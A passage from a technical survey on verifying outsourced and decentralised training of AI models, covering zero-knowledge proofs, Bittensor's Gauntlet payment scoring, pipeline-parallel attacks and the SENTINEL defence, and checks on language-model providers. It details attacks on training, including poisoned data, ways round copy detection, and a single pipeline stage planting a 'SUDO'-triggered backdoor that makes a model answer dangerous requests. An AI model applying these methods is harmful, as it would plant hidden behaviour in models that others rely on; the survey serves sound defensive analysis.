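or about once in 27 rounds. An attacker who cheats in every round can't expect to last much longer than that, and in practice all seven had usually been banned within 150 rounds. Gorbunov and colleagues also proved that attackers can cheat only a limited number of times on average, however long training lasts.

With strong clipping and two validators per round, an image classifier quickly recovered its earlier accuracy after every attack tested. The validators used an eighth of the group's computing power. One validator was enough against every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Without attackers, strong clipping reduced the classifier's final accuracy by 0.6%. The language model ALBERT-large also recovered, although some attacks first increased its loss considerably.

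A false result in a single round is much less dangerous here than with a lone performer, because clipping limits how far it can move the model. But the system needs public data and performers whose results match exactly, and a ban after one mismatch would also exclude honest owners of faulty GPUs.

### Proving every round

A performer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that every round was correct without revealing the data or the parameters. The performer first translates the training program into a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, then constructs a proof that the result satisfies all of them. Checking the proof takes little work, but constructing it takes far more work than the training.

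Xing and colleagues use Groth16, one of the most common proof schemes, to illustrate how much time and storage proofs can require. A Groth16 proof for VGG16, an image network with 138 million parameters, would take ten years to generate, and the keys would take up more than 1,000 terabytes. vCNN, a scheme designed for this kind of network, is 18,000 times as efficient, which would reduce ten years to about five hours. A later scheme, ZENO, takes 48 seconds. However, vCNN and ZENO prove only that a trained network computed its answer correctly.

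The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" because it involves many dependent steps and often random choices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a job of 10,000 steps would take 102 days to prove. Each new proof also covers the previous ones, and the requester can check it in 0.13 seconds. Arun and colleagues estimate that generating a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program.

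Recent systems reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving a smaller task, LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves a language model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves all parts of a LoRA step, including the gradients and the parameter update. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving a step takes 17 seconds with a smaller set of added parameters and 31 seconds with a larger one. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days. The requester could check the final proof on a laptop in less than a fifth of a second.

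Liang and colleagues consider proving the full training of a language model too computationally demanding to be practical, and their system proves only the finished model's score on test texts. The performer commits to the model, an auditor chooses the texts, and the performer then proves the score. A proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of timings for separate operations, not measurements of complete proofs.

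The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training because the proof doesn't cover training. A performer who skipped half the rounds would pass if the model still scored well enough. The test would also miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include its trigger.

Mistakes in how a system uses proofs can make them worthless. Groth16 requires a one-time setup that produces secret numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Xing and colleagues found six systems that let the performer run this setup. In *VeriML*, the requester generates the keys instead.

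### Valid proofs from poisoned data

Even a perfect proof of training doesn't stop poisoned data from producing a poisoned model. In the delivery example, the performer with the five-day delivery could record it as taking 0 days. At w = 2, its gradient would then be 2(2 − 0) = +4. Training would move w towards 2.33 days instead of 4, even though every performer could prove that it calculated its gradient correctly.

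The requester can rule out this substitution if it supplies the data and the proof covers the exact examples used, as in *VeriML*. The model would still be poisoned if the requester had unknowingly collected poisoned examples from the internet.

A performer with private data can commit to its dataset in advance, which prevents it from changing the data later but doesn't show that the data was genuine to begin with. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, has the performer commit to both its data and its model and prove that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request calculations on either, with proofs that the answers are correct. An auditor could use this to search for a false record, but would have to know what to look for.

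In federated learning, clients can also prove that their updates have certain properties, so the server can reject suspicious ones without seeing them. Xing and colleagues list 11 such schemes. The proof guarantees that the client tested for these properties correctly, but the test can still reject an honest update or accept a poisoned one.

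## Paid training open to anyone

A requester can also pay for better results without checking how the performers got them. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) used this idea for Gauntlet, a scoring system that pays strangers to train a language model together. They argue that methods such as *Proof-of-Learning*, which repeat the agreed computation, don't allow for performers who improve on it, for instance by using more data than the requester specified.

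Gauntlet ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Bittensor consists of subnets, each with its own task and rules for earning tokens. Anyone could join Gauntlet's subnet as a peer, without approval or identification. In 2025 its peers trained Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They then trained Covenant-72B, which the organisers reported in March 2026.

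In each round, the peers train the current model on their own hardware and upload compressed pseudo-gradients to cloud storage that the whole network can read. A validator, who acts as the requester, scores some of these updates and decides which ones go into the model. The validator also publishes the scores on the blockchain, where they determine each peer's pay.

### Copied and duplicated updates

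Public storage makes it easy to get paid for someone else's work. Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet to stop two kinds of free-riding:

- In peer copying, a peer downloads another peer's update and submits it as its own before the round's deadline.
- In duplicate registration, one owner registers several accounts and submits the same update from all of them.

A copied update lowers the loss as much as the original, so a validator that measured only quality would pay for the same work several times. Free-riders who copy updates want the pay rather than the model, which every peer can download anyway. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an explainer about the subnet, reports that some peers earned a high score honestly and then switched off their machines.

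### How Gauntlet scores a peer

The validator first measures how much a peer's update lowers the model's loss:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the current model, Δ the peer's update and D a random sample of the training data. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate, because one peer's update is noisier than an average of many. A positive score means the update improves the model.

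LossScores vary greatly between rounds, even for a peer that keeps doing the same thing, so a peer's score in one round is a poor guide to its score in the next. The order of the peers within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore picks a few peers at random, ranks them by LossScore, and uses the ranking to adjust each one's LossRating with OpenSkill, a system that rates players by whom they beat.

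To detect copying, the validator assigns each peer its own part of the training data in every round. Training on particular examples usually lowers the loss on those examples more than on others. The validator compares the two and keeps a running average μ for each peer:

μ_new = γ · μ_old + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps more on the random data. γ sets how slowly the average changes. A peer that trains on its assigned data tends to have a positive μ. A copier's update comes from another peer's data, so the two signs are about equally likely and μ stays near zero.

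These tests take a lot of computation, so the validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of peers. A peer fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is out of date. To test for an outdated copy, the validator compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own:

SyncScore = average of |θ_validator − θ_peer| / α

In Templar-1B, every round moved each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate α, so the SyncScore is roughly the number of rounds of updates a peer has missed. The limit was 3. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so ten failures in a row leave less than 6% of it. The validator checks the current contributors in every round, which quickly removes anyone who earns a good score and then switches off. But a peer can keep its copy of the model up to date by applying the published updates, so passing these checks doesn't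 show that it trained.

The final score is

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

In Templar-1B, only the 15 peers with the highest scores contributed to the new model, all equally. To calculate pay, the validator subtracts the lowest PeerScore from each peer's score, squares the results, and divides each square by the sum of the squares.

Squaring favours one strong peer over several weak ones. Suppose an owner can run a single peer that scores 20 above the lowest, or two that each score 10 above it. The single peer counts for 20² = 400 and the pair for 2 × 10² = 200. However, squaring doesn't deter an owner from submitting copies of an excellent update through several accounts. If the copies could keep its high score, each account would earn a full share, so Gauntlet has to rely on the assigned data to lower the copies' scores.

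### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Four peers submit updates in the same round, with γ = 0.9. The first is an ordinary worker, and the second trains on more data. The third, a copier, resubmits the second worker's update. The fourth, a saboteur who has worked honestly until now, sends an update that makes the model worse.

| Peer | Fall in loss, random data | Fall in loss, assigned data | μ before and after | LossRating | PeerScore | Share of pay |
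|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger worker | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.60, 0.64 | 30 | 19.2 | 51% |
| Ordinary worker | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.60, 0.64 | 25 | 16.0 | 36% |
| Copier | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.10, −0.01 | 30 | −0.3 | 0% |
| Saboteur | −0.015 | −0.018 | 0.60, 0.44 | 22 | 9.7 | 13% |

The copier has the same LossRating as the larger worker but earns nothing, because its μ has fallen just below zero. A run of lucky signs can push μ to 0.2 or more for a while, and the copier can then earn something. The formula measures pay from the lowest score, so a copier with a score of zero also earns something whenever another peer's score is negative.

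The saboteur's earlier good work still counts when the saboteur submits a harmful update. It receives 13% of the pay for that update, which goes into the model unless at least 15 peers have higher scores.

### One harmful update

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer can get a bad update into the model before its score falls. Their example is an update so large that including it once disrupts the average. Learn Bittensor describes a similar attack one Christmas Day, when somebody sent pseudo-gradients with very large values and disrupted the whole subnet. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and then strengthened the defences.

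The loss test can miss an oversized update. In Templar-1B, the validator applied only the sign of each entry when it measured the loss, so an update multiplied by a million would get the same LossScore as the original. The system instead made all updates the same length before averaging them, by dividing each compressed update q by its own length:

q ← q / ‖q‖

After averaging the updates, the system kept only the signs of the averaged update, so no parameter could move further than α in one round. Lidin and colleagues report that equalising the lengths of the updates greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious peers, but they give no figures. Equalising the lengths did not affect training in simulations where everyone cooperated. The organisers of Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length, also to keep any one peer from dominating.

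Giving every update the same length limits each peer's influence, but a harmful update can still do damage. Suppose 14 honest updates of length 1 all point the same way and one attacker's update points the opposite way. The average is then 13/15, or 87%, of what it would be with 15 honest peers. If the honest updates instead point in unrelated directions, their combined length is only about √14 = 3.7, and the attacker's update is 27% as long. Five colluding peers whose updates all point the same way could then outweigh ten honest ones, with a combined length of 5 against √10 = 3.2. Real updates fall somewhere between these two cases. Learn Bittensor, without citing a test, puts the tolerance for mistakes in such training at only 5% to 7.5%, and one contributor out of 15 is 6.7%.

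A saboteur can also do harm for more than one round. The Templar-1B validators could test only five peers per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates in each average were included without a loss test that round. About 200 GPUs took part, according to Learn Bittensor, and a round lasted 84 seconds. If each GPU had been a separate peer, a validator choosing at random would have tested each one about once an hour. In the invented example, the saboteur's μ would fall below zero after five bad tests in a row, though the saboteur would probably drop out of the top 15 sooner.

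Loss tests on ordinary text rarely reveal a backdoor, so a peer planting one could keep a high score and contribute in every round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that their scoring may miss some malicious behaviour. An attacker who sends unscaled updates needs many rounds, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, but the Templar-1B run lasted 20,000 rounds.

### Ways around the copying test

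Comparing assigned and random data shows whether an update fits a peer's own data, but does not measure how much work the peer did. A copier could train briefly on its assigned data and add the result to another peer's update. An owner with ten accounts could train one update on all ten sets of assigned data and submit it from each account. Each copy would fit its account's data, though less closely than if the owner had trained on that set alone.

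In Covenant-72B, the assigned data sets could also overlap, and a copier whose data overlapped with its victim's would have a better chance of passing. A peer received a negative score if its update helped more on random data than on its assigned data. This is a stricter response to copying, but it relies on the same comparison.

Lidin and colleagues simulated three peers: one that processed 400,000 tokens per round, one that processed 800,000, and one that paused early on and stayed three rounds behind. The peer that processed 800,000 tokens soon had the highest rating and the delayed peer the lowest. A peer that has missed three rounds has a SyncScore of at most 3 while the learning rate stays the same, so it might pass the synchronisation check. The simulation gives some evidence that the ratings catch faults that the quick checks miss. However, those faults were accidental, and Lidin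 and colleagues report no simulation of copying, duplicate registration or poisoning.

### Results of the two training runs

| | Templar-1B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 100 to 200 billion tokens (estimate) | about 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Rounds | 20,000 | about 6,200 |
| Expected hardware per peer | one H100 GPU | at least eight B200 GPUs |
| Peers submitting updates per round | not reported | 24.4 on average |
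| Updates used per round | 15 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 |

Lidin and colleagues compared Templar-1B with a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps. The two scored almost the same on three benchmarks: 51.0% each on HellaSwag, 71.4% against 71.9% on PIQA, and 59.2% against 58.9% on ARC-Easy. Templar-1B's loss fell faster in the first half of training, which suggests that the pay encouraged peers to process more data or tune their methods. But the conventional model used 120 billion tokens, and nobody knows exactly how many the peers used.

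Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower on HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta trained its model on nearly twice as much text, and *Covenant-72B* notes that differences in data and training methods make the comparison inexact.

These scores show that strangers can train a useful model together, and that any attacks during the runs did not ruin it. They are weak evidence that Gauntlet prevented damage, because neither team trained a comparison model with the same peers and without Gauntlet's scoring. They also don't rule out a backdoor, and neither paper reports a search for one.

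### Rejected updates and missing figures

On average, 7.5 of the 24.4 updates submitted in each round of Covenant-72B's training didn't go into the model. This was 31% of submissions, or roughly 46,000 over the whole run. *Covenant-72B* lists failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons but doesn't give a count for each, so the number of attacks could be anywhere from zero to many thousands.

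Some peers lost out to better ones because the organisers kept more peers active than they needed, to replace any that left. But the limit of 20 contributors per round doesn't explain all the rejections. If at least 20 peers had submitted acceptable updates in every round, the average number of contributors would have been 20 instead of 16.9.

Honest peers could also fail because of the validator. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report by the company that organised the run, describes a validator that became unstable, sometimes because it ran out of memory. This could leave peers with outdated copies of the model, which Gauntlet penalises. The company changed the reward system to reduce synchronisation and timing problems. It's hard to tell how well those changes worked without a count of wrongly rejected peers.

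The number of participants is uncertain too. *Covenant-72B* reports that at least 70 account numbers contributed to the model, and calls this a lower bound on the number of participants because an account number can pass to a new owner. But one owner can hold several account numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 participants. Each peer is required to have eight expensive GPUs, which makes it costly to participate honestly through many accounts but doesn't make it costly to register duplicate accounts.

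### Control of the validators

Gauntlet protects the model from peers but requires them to trust the validators. Bittensor requires validators to deposit tokens, known as a stake, and combines their scores to set pay. In Templar-1B, the validator with the largest stake also chose the list of contributors and supplied the official copy of the model. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove. Covenant-72B still relied on one leading validator for its official copies.

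*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all of the network's active subnets. Stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance had only a weak effect on them. The study recommends tying pay more closely to performance and limiting the influence of very large stakes. Its results describe Bittensor as a whole, so Gauntlet may have rewarded good work better than the average subnet did.

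Clark (2026), writing as an outside observer in *ImportAI 449*, compared Covenant-72B's performance to that of LLaMA-2, a 2023 model. He estimated that the run used about 160 chips, while the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands. He considered this kind of training worth watching but far from the frontier. He didn't assess the security of the scoring.

### After Covenant-72B

The subnet next held a contest called Crusades, which paid for efficient training code instead of updates. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the top entry received about 5% of the subnet's usual rewards for participants, and that the organisers destroyed the rest, or all of the rewards if they detected cheating. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, Covenant AI admitted that participants "broke" the first version within a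 day. The company took this as evidence that incentives encourage ingenuity, but it also shows how quickly paid strangers can find a weakness in a scoring system.

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control of a supposedly decentralised system and of suspending payments to the company's subnets. The price of TAO fell 15% within two hours. Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend such payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Dare and Steeves are both co-authors of the Gauntlet paper. Whichever of them was right, a system for scoring peers can't remove the risk that whoever controls the network will withhold the peers' pay.

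Steeves rebuilt the subnet under the name Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, he said he had written the original version of the old mechanism and now considered it "limited". Teutonic replaced Gauntlet with a contest between complete models. A participant trains the current best model further, by any method, and submits the result as a challenger. The validator then tests both models on the same texts.

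dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the resulting model, gives the rule for winning. The challenger's average loss must be lower by more than 0.0015, with enough statistical confidence that luck would rarely produce the result. The test texts depend on a code from the blockchain entry that records the submission, which makes them hard to predict. From June 2 to August 10, 2026, the subnet held 2,163 such contests, and the challenger won 203. The best model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

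An exact copy of the current model can't win this contest, because it doesn't lower the loss. But poisoning becomes easier in one respect, because a winning challenger replaces the whole shared model. A backdoored challenger only has to improve slightly on ordinary text to become every later participant's starting point.

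## Wrong signals inside a model split across machines

Each peer in Covenant-72B needed at least eight expensive GPUs because it trained a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism lets people with smaller machines take part because each participant holds only one stage, a block of consecutive layers. Pluralis, a company that develops this kind of training, reports that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in an open run. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a primer for a paid system that also splits the model, warns that malicious participants can disrupt training if the incentives don't work.

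### How one wrong signal spreads

Each stage passes intermediate values, called activations, to the next. The last stage uses them to calculate the loss. The stages then pass back correction signals called activation gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a performer's activations changed. The performer uses them to calculate the parameter gradients for its own layers.

Suppose a model has three stages that multiply their input by 1, 2 and 2. An input of 1 becomes 1, then 2, then 4. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is the squared error, the gradients for the three multipliers are −8, −4 and −4, so all three should rise. If the performer running the middle stage sends −2 instead of 2, the output becomes −4, and the gradients for the first and last multipliers become −72 and +36. The first and last performers calculate correctly, but the first raises its multiplier nine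 times as much as it should, and the last lowers its multiplier when it should raise it.

A false correction signal has a narrower effect. If the middle performer computes correctly on the forward pass but sends back +8 instead of −8, only the first multiplier gets a wrong update.

Robust aggregation needs several versions of the same value to compare, but in a single pipeline only one performer computes each stage. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a lack of comparable values and point out that an honest stage has to rely on whatever the previous stage sends.

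Large systems run several pipelines side by side, so each stage has several performers (replicas) with the same layers. Performers in the same stage work on different texts, so averaging their activations would mix the texts up. They average their parameter gradients, and a robust rule could replace that average, but by then a false activation may have spoiled the gradients of honest performers in the same pipeline. If a quarter of the performers in each of 13 stages are attackers, placed at random, a pipeline has a 2.4% chance (0.75¹³) of containing none, so a minority of attackers in every stage can spoil most of the gradients.

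### Repeating the previous stage's work

Lu and colleagues tested two simple attacks by one stage of a pipeline that spanned six machines. One reversed the signs of activations, and the other replaced the backward signals with random noise. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower for better models. Without an attack, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 53 on web text. At an attack rate of 70%, its perplexity was 3,226 with reversed activations and 2,065 with noise in the backward signals.

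At a rate of 30%, some attacked models did better than the clean one, perhaps because the clean model had overfitted (learned its training texts too closely). That makes the clean models a poor baseline for judging weak attacks.

Their defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. Each stage's performer receives the previous stage's input and output, repeats the calculation and raises an alarm if the results differ. The input comes directly from the stage that produced it, so a cheating performer can't invent a matching input and output. If a trusted server relays the signals, an alarm narrows the fault to two performers, the one that did the work and the one that reported it. The system then skips both stages for that step instead of restarting it.

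The paper's 100% detection rate comes from a logical argument, as the experiments tested the recovery method but not detection. The argument assumes that only one stage is malicious, but two neighbouring stages could cheat together if one did not report the other. It also assumes that honest results match exactly, which is hard to guarantee across different types of GPU.

Doing all the work twice is expensive too. *SENTINEL* estimates that it would halve the training speed, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483.

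### Seven attacks on the signals

SENTINEL, a system from Pluralis, looks for unusual signals without repeating the computation. The paper lists seven attacks but doesn't sort them by motive, though the amount of computation each requires is a good guide. A free-rider can use an attack that replaces the computation, but altering a correct result saves no computation, so it only makes sense as poisoning.

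| Attack | What the performer sends | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | All zeros or all ones | Free-riding |
| Random values | Numbers drawn from a normal distribution | Free-riding |
| Delay | Its own values from some steps earlier | Free-riding |
| Scaling | The correct values times a fixed number, such as −1 | Poisoning |
| Random sign | The correct values with some signs flipped | Poisoning |
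| Bias addition | The correct values plus random noise | Poisoning |
| Invisible noise | Noise that stays near the edge of the values' normal range | Poisoning |

The last attack adapts the one from *A Little Is Enough*. The delay attack saves work only temporarily, because a performer with 100 steps of stored values has to reuse them or start computing again once they run out.

The list leaves out stages that free-ride by passing their input on unchanged. This could be hard to notice, because a transformer layer adds its result to its input, and the change may be small. Lu and colleagues built a system that skips suspicious stages and found that models still trained well, which suggests an idle stage might do little visible harm.

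### Comparing each signal with a running average

SENTINEL places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages. All signals pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations h from the stage's d replicas:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · (h₁ + … + h_d) / d

In the main experiments, β is 0.9 for activations, so the average covers roughly the last ten steps. A second average, with β = 0.8, covers the backward signals. The verifier measures how far each new signal is from the running average in four ways:

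- The mean absolute difference averages the gaps between corresponding values.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first puts both lists on the same scale, then averages the squared gaps.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of values with the opposite sign.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both signals onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed.

For example, if the running average is (2, −1, 3, 1) and a performer sends (2, 1, 3, 1), the mean absolute difference is 0.5 and the sign flip ratio is 25%.

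The verifier flags a signal if any of the four distances is abnormal. To decide what is normal, it looks at the distances it accepted over the last 100 steps. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of them fall. It flags a distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 9, 10 and 11 and k = 1.5, the system accepts distances between 7 and 13. It flags distances that are too small, such as 5, as well as those that are too large, so a performer can't pass the check by sending back a copy of the running average. The system adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate low.

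The verifier bans a performer immediately if a flagged deviation is about 100 times the threshold. Any smaller flagged deviation adds one to the performer's counter, and the verifier bans the performer when the counter reaches five. The counter falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row. A performer could therefore cheat about once every 100 steps without reaching five, though the verifier would still limit the damage each time. The verifier tells later verifiers not to blame the performers who receive the false signal, and it replaces the affected backward signals with their running average.

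If more than half of a stage's performers are flagged at once, SENTINEL treats this as a change in training and lets the signals through. With eight performers, this takes five flags, so three attackers could get their signals through if two honest performers were flagged at the same time.

### Results against single attacks

The main experiment trained a version of Llama 3 with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. It used 128 performers, eight in each of 16 stages. In each stage open to attackers, two of the eight performers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious performers attacked at a time. The table shows the final loss, which was 3.82 without an attack.

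| Attack | Activations, no checks | Activations, SENTINEL | Backward signals, no checks | Backward signals, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.83 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 3.83 | 9.60 | 3.82 |
| Delay of 100 steps | 7.68 | 3.84 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| All signs reversed | 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 10% of signs flipped | 4.62 | 3.82 | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Bias addition | 3.89 | 3.83 | 10.81 | 3.83 |
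| Invisible noise (99%) | 7.68 | 3.83 | 4.18 | 3.94 |

Sending zeros as activations takes no computation, yet it did the most damage. A zero activation in a pipeline removes all the information about the text that later stages would have received, whereas a free-rider's zero update in federated learning only shortens the step. Zeros make the model assign equal probability to all of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 11.76. That figure may therefore partly reflect zeros that attackers sent during the final test, as well as damage to the parameters. SENTINEL banned these attackers after 6.5 steps on average, close to the minimum, since a ban requires five flags.

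The detection method never caught performers who reversed or flipped the signs of backward signals. These attacks raised the loss to between 3.89 and 3.99. *SENTINEL* argues that undetected attacks have little effect, but the largest increase, 0.17, cancels over a third of the gain from training six times as long. Without attackers, the same model reached a loss of 3.35 after 30,000 steps.

On another set of web texts, the attack that flipped 1% of backward signs also caused false alarms. The reported percentages correspond to four of 24 attackers caught and 29 honest performers wrongly flagged.

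The paper proves that attackers who stay below a fixed threshold can move the final model only a limited distance from where it would otherwise settle. The limit depends on how much later stages amplify an error. If every later stage enlarged an error by 20%, an error from stage 2 would be about 13 times as large by stage 16. The proof doesn't cover the adjustable threshold that the system uses in practice. That threshold depends on recently accepted signals, so attackers might be able to raise it gradually.

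Memory made a large difference in the test with delayed activations. A version that compared signals only with the current step's average caught every attacker, but more than three quarters of the performers it flagged were honest, and the loss reached 6.25. The full system made no mistakes.

*SENTINEL* also reports a test against attackers who kept their own running average and added a drift in a fixed direction. The system caught all of them. Without checks, this attack raised the loss to 7.78, so the drift was large, and the result is weak evidence about whether the system would catch attackers who drift more slowly.

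### Mixed attacks, larger models and collusion

In a harder test, three of the eight performers in each open stage were malicious, and all of them began attacking at the same time, each with a randomly chosen attack. SENTINEL caught 36 of the 39 attackers (92%) and wrongly flagged seven honest performers, so 84% of the performers it flagged were malicious. The final loss was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack. No single distance measure did as well, and the sign flip ratio alone left the loss at 8.88.

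The settings didn't always suit larger models:

- With 1.2 billion parameters and 64 performers, SENTINEL missed every attacker who added noise. It caught all those who sent delayed activations, but only 37.5% of the performers it flagged were malicious. That is also the share of attackers in each open stage, so flagging everyone there would have given the same result.
- With 4 billion parameters and 176 performers, it caught 69% of the attackers in a mixture of activation attacks. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

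The researchers studied collusion by varying how many of the attackers acted together. The attackers added invisible noise to the activations, and three of the eight performers in each stage were again malicious. Detection remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers colluded. Above that level, SENTINEL flagged many more honest performers, which lowered its precision (the share of flagged performers who are malicious).

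Collusion in these experiments mainly means attacking at the same time. The tests don't cover attackers who divide an error between stages or who all try to join the same stage.

A more realistic trial used SWARM, a system that sends each batch of text to whichever machine is free in the next stage. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that the company's open training system builds on the same idea. The trial ran on 128 cloud machines for 2,500 steps, and 15% of the attackers acted together. Against mixed attacks on activations and backward signals, SENTINEL caught two thirds of the attackers without flagging any honest ones, and training continued normally.

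Flexible routing also lets an undetected attacker reach any performer in the next stage and corrupt the running averages of many verifiers. The verifiers might then flag all the honest performers in a stage.

### Which parts the requester must trust

The verifiers can read and replace every signal, so the requester has to control them, which gives an open network a central authority. The added cost is small because verifiers need only ordinary processors. The paper prices a verifier at about $0.15 an hour and a GPU performer at $1.21, so 32 verifiers would add about 3% to the bill for 128 performers.

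The requester must also run the first stage and the last two, because these stages handle the text and calculate the loss. An attacker running one of them could change the data or the correct answers without sending an unusual signal. With 16 stages and eight replicas, the requester must therefore run 24 of the 128 machines.

Everyone must also be honest during the warm-up, when the verifiers learn what normal signals look like. The warm-up took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiment, and starting the checks earlier caused many false alarms. The researchers suggest that a requester could first run a single pipeline on its own machines and let the public join later, which would slow the start of training.

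### The honest-majority bound

SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half of the performers in each stage are malicious. An honest majority in the whole network doesn't guarantee this, because chance can put too many attackers in one stage. *SENTINEL* gives a bound for random assignment. With p stages and d replicas, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of attackers b satisfies

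b ≤ dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For the paper's own arrangement, d = 8 and p = 16. With ε = 0.05, which means 95% confidence, the limit is

64 − 16 × √(4 × ln 320) = 64 − 76.9 = −12.9

A negative limit guarantees nothing, even with no attackers. The bound reaches zero only if the requester accepts a 29% risk of failure.

The problem is partly that the formula underestimates the chance of an honest majority in small groups. If each performer has the same independent chance of being malicious, 11 attackers among 128 performers (9%) leave a 95% chance that all 16 stages have an honest majority. With 25% malicious, that chance falls to about 14%. The experiments avoided this risk by placing exactly two attackers in each open stage.

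More replicas help a great deal. With d = 100, the limit becomes

800 − 16 × √(50 × ln 320) ≈ 528

or 33% of the 1,600 performers. At 25% malicious, the exact chance that any stage lacks an honest majority is below one in 100,000.

These figures assume that performers are assigned to stages at random. If attackers can choose their stage, or leave and rejoin until they land in the one they want, four accounts in a network of 128, about 3% of the total, can make up half of a stage with eight performers.

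### A backdoor from a single stage

SENTINEL deals with attacks that disrupt training and doesn't try to detect backdoors. Ersoy and colleagues showed that one middle stage can plant a backdoor, although its owner sees neither the text that enters the model nor the text that comes out. Their attacker prepares in advance with a public copy of the starting model. It freezes all the other stages and trains its own until the whole model answers dangerous requests that end with the word "SUDO". The difference between the trained stage and the original is the backdoor:

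backdoor = trained stage − original stage

During the real job, which fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker added this difference to its stage in small parts. The finished model answered 94% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% after honest fine-tuning. The loss on ordinary finance text hardly changed. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* points out that the loss jumped at the start when the attacker added the whole difference at once, so a requester could have noticed.

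Gensyn, the company where the two lead authors work, concludes that "learning based verification systems may not provide any security". The experiment didn't test SENTINEL or any other system that checks the signals between stages, so this is a prediction. It is plausible because the trigger doesn't need to appear in the training text. The verifiers would then see only the activations for ordinary text, and the backdoor might barely affect those activations.

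Repeating the stage's work could expose the change, provided the checker updates its own copy of the layers rather than taking the parameters from the attacker. Running several replicas of the stage would also make the attack harder, since averaging their parameter updates should dilute a change made by any one.

The attacker has to either know which layers it will hold or prepare a backdoor for every possible stage, which takes extra work. In the only model that Ersoy and colleagues tested, each stage was a quarter of the layers. An attacker with one layer out of 16 would control a smaller share of the model, and might find it harder to change how the whole model behaves.

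## Language-model providers that return the wrong text

Some performers are providers that sell answers from a language model. The requester sends a question and receives only the text of the answer. A provider can free-ride by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it sells. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but answers with the 70-billion one. A provider could also run a quantised copy of the advertised model, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

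A single answer reveals little about the model behind it. Language models normally choose each token at random from several likely ones, so an honest provider gives different answers to the same question. Cai and colleagues switched this randomness off and tested 100 prompts on commercial providers and on their own copies of two models. The providers never returned exactly the same text as those copies.

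### Comparing many answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the provider and one from a trusted copy of the model. They count two answers as similar if many positions hold the same token, then calculate

distance = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose answers from the same set agree in 30% of positions and answers from different sets agree in 20%. The distance is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If the same model produced both sets, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the researchers repeat the calculation with two sets from the trusted copy.

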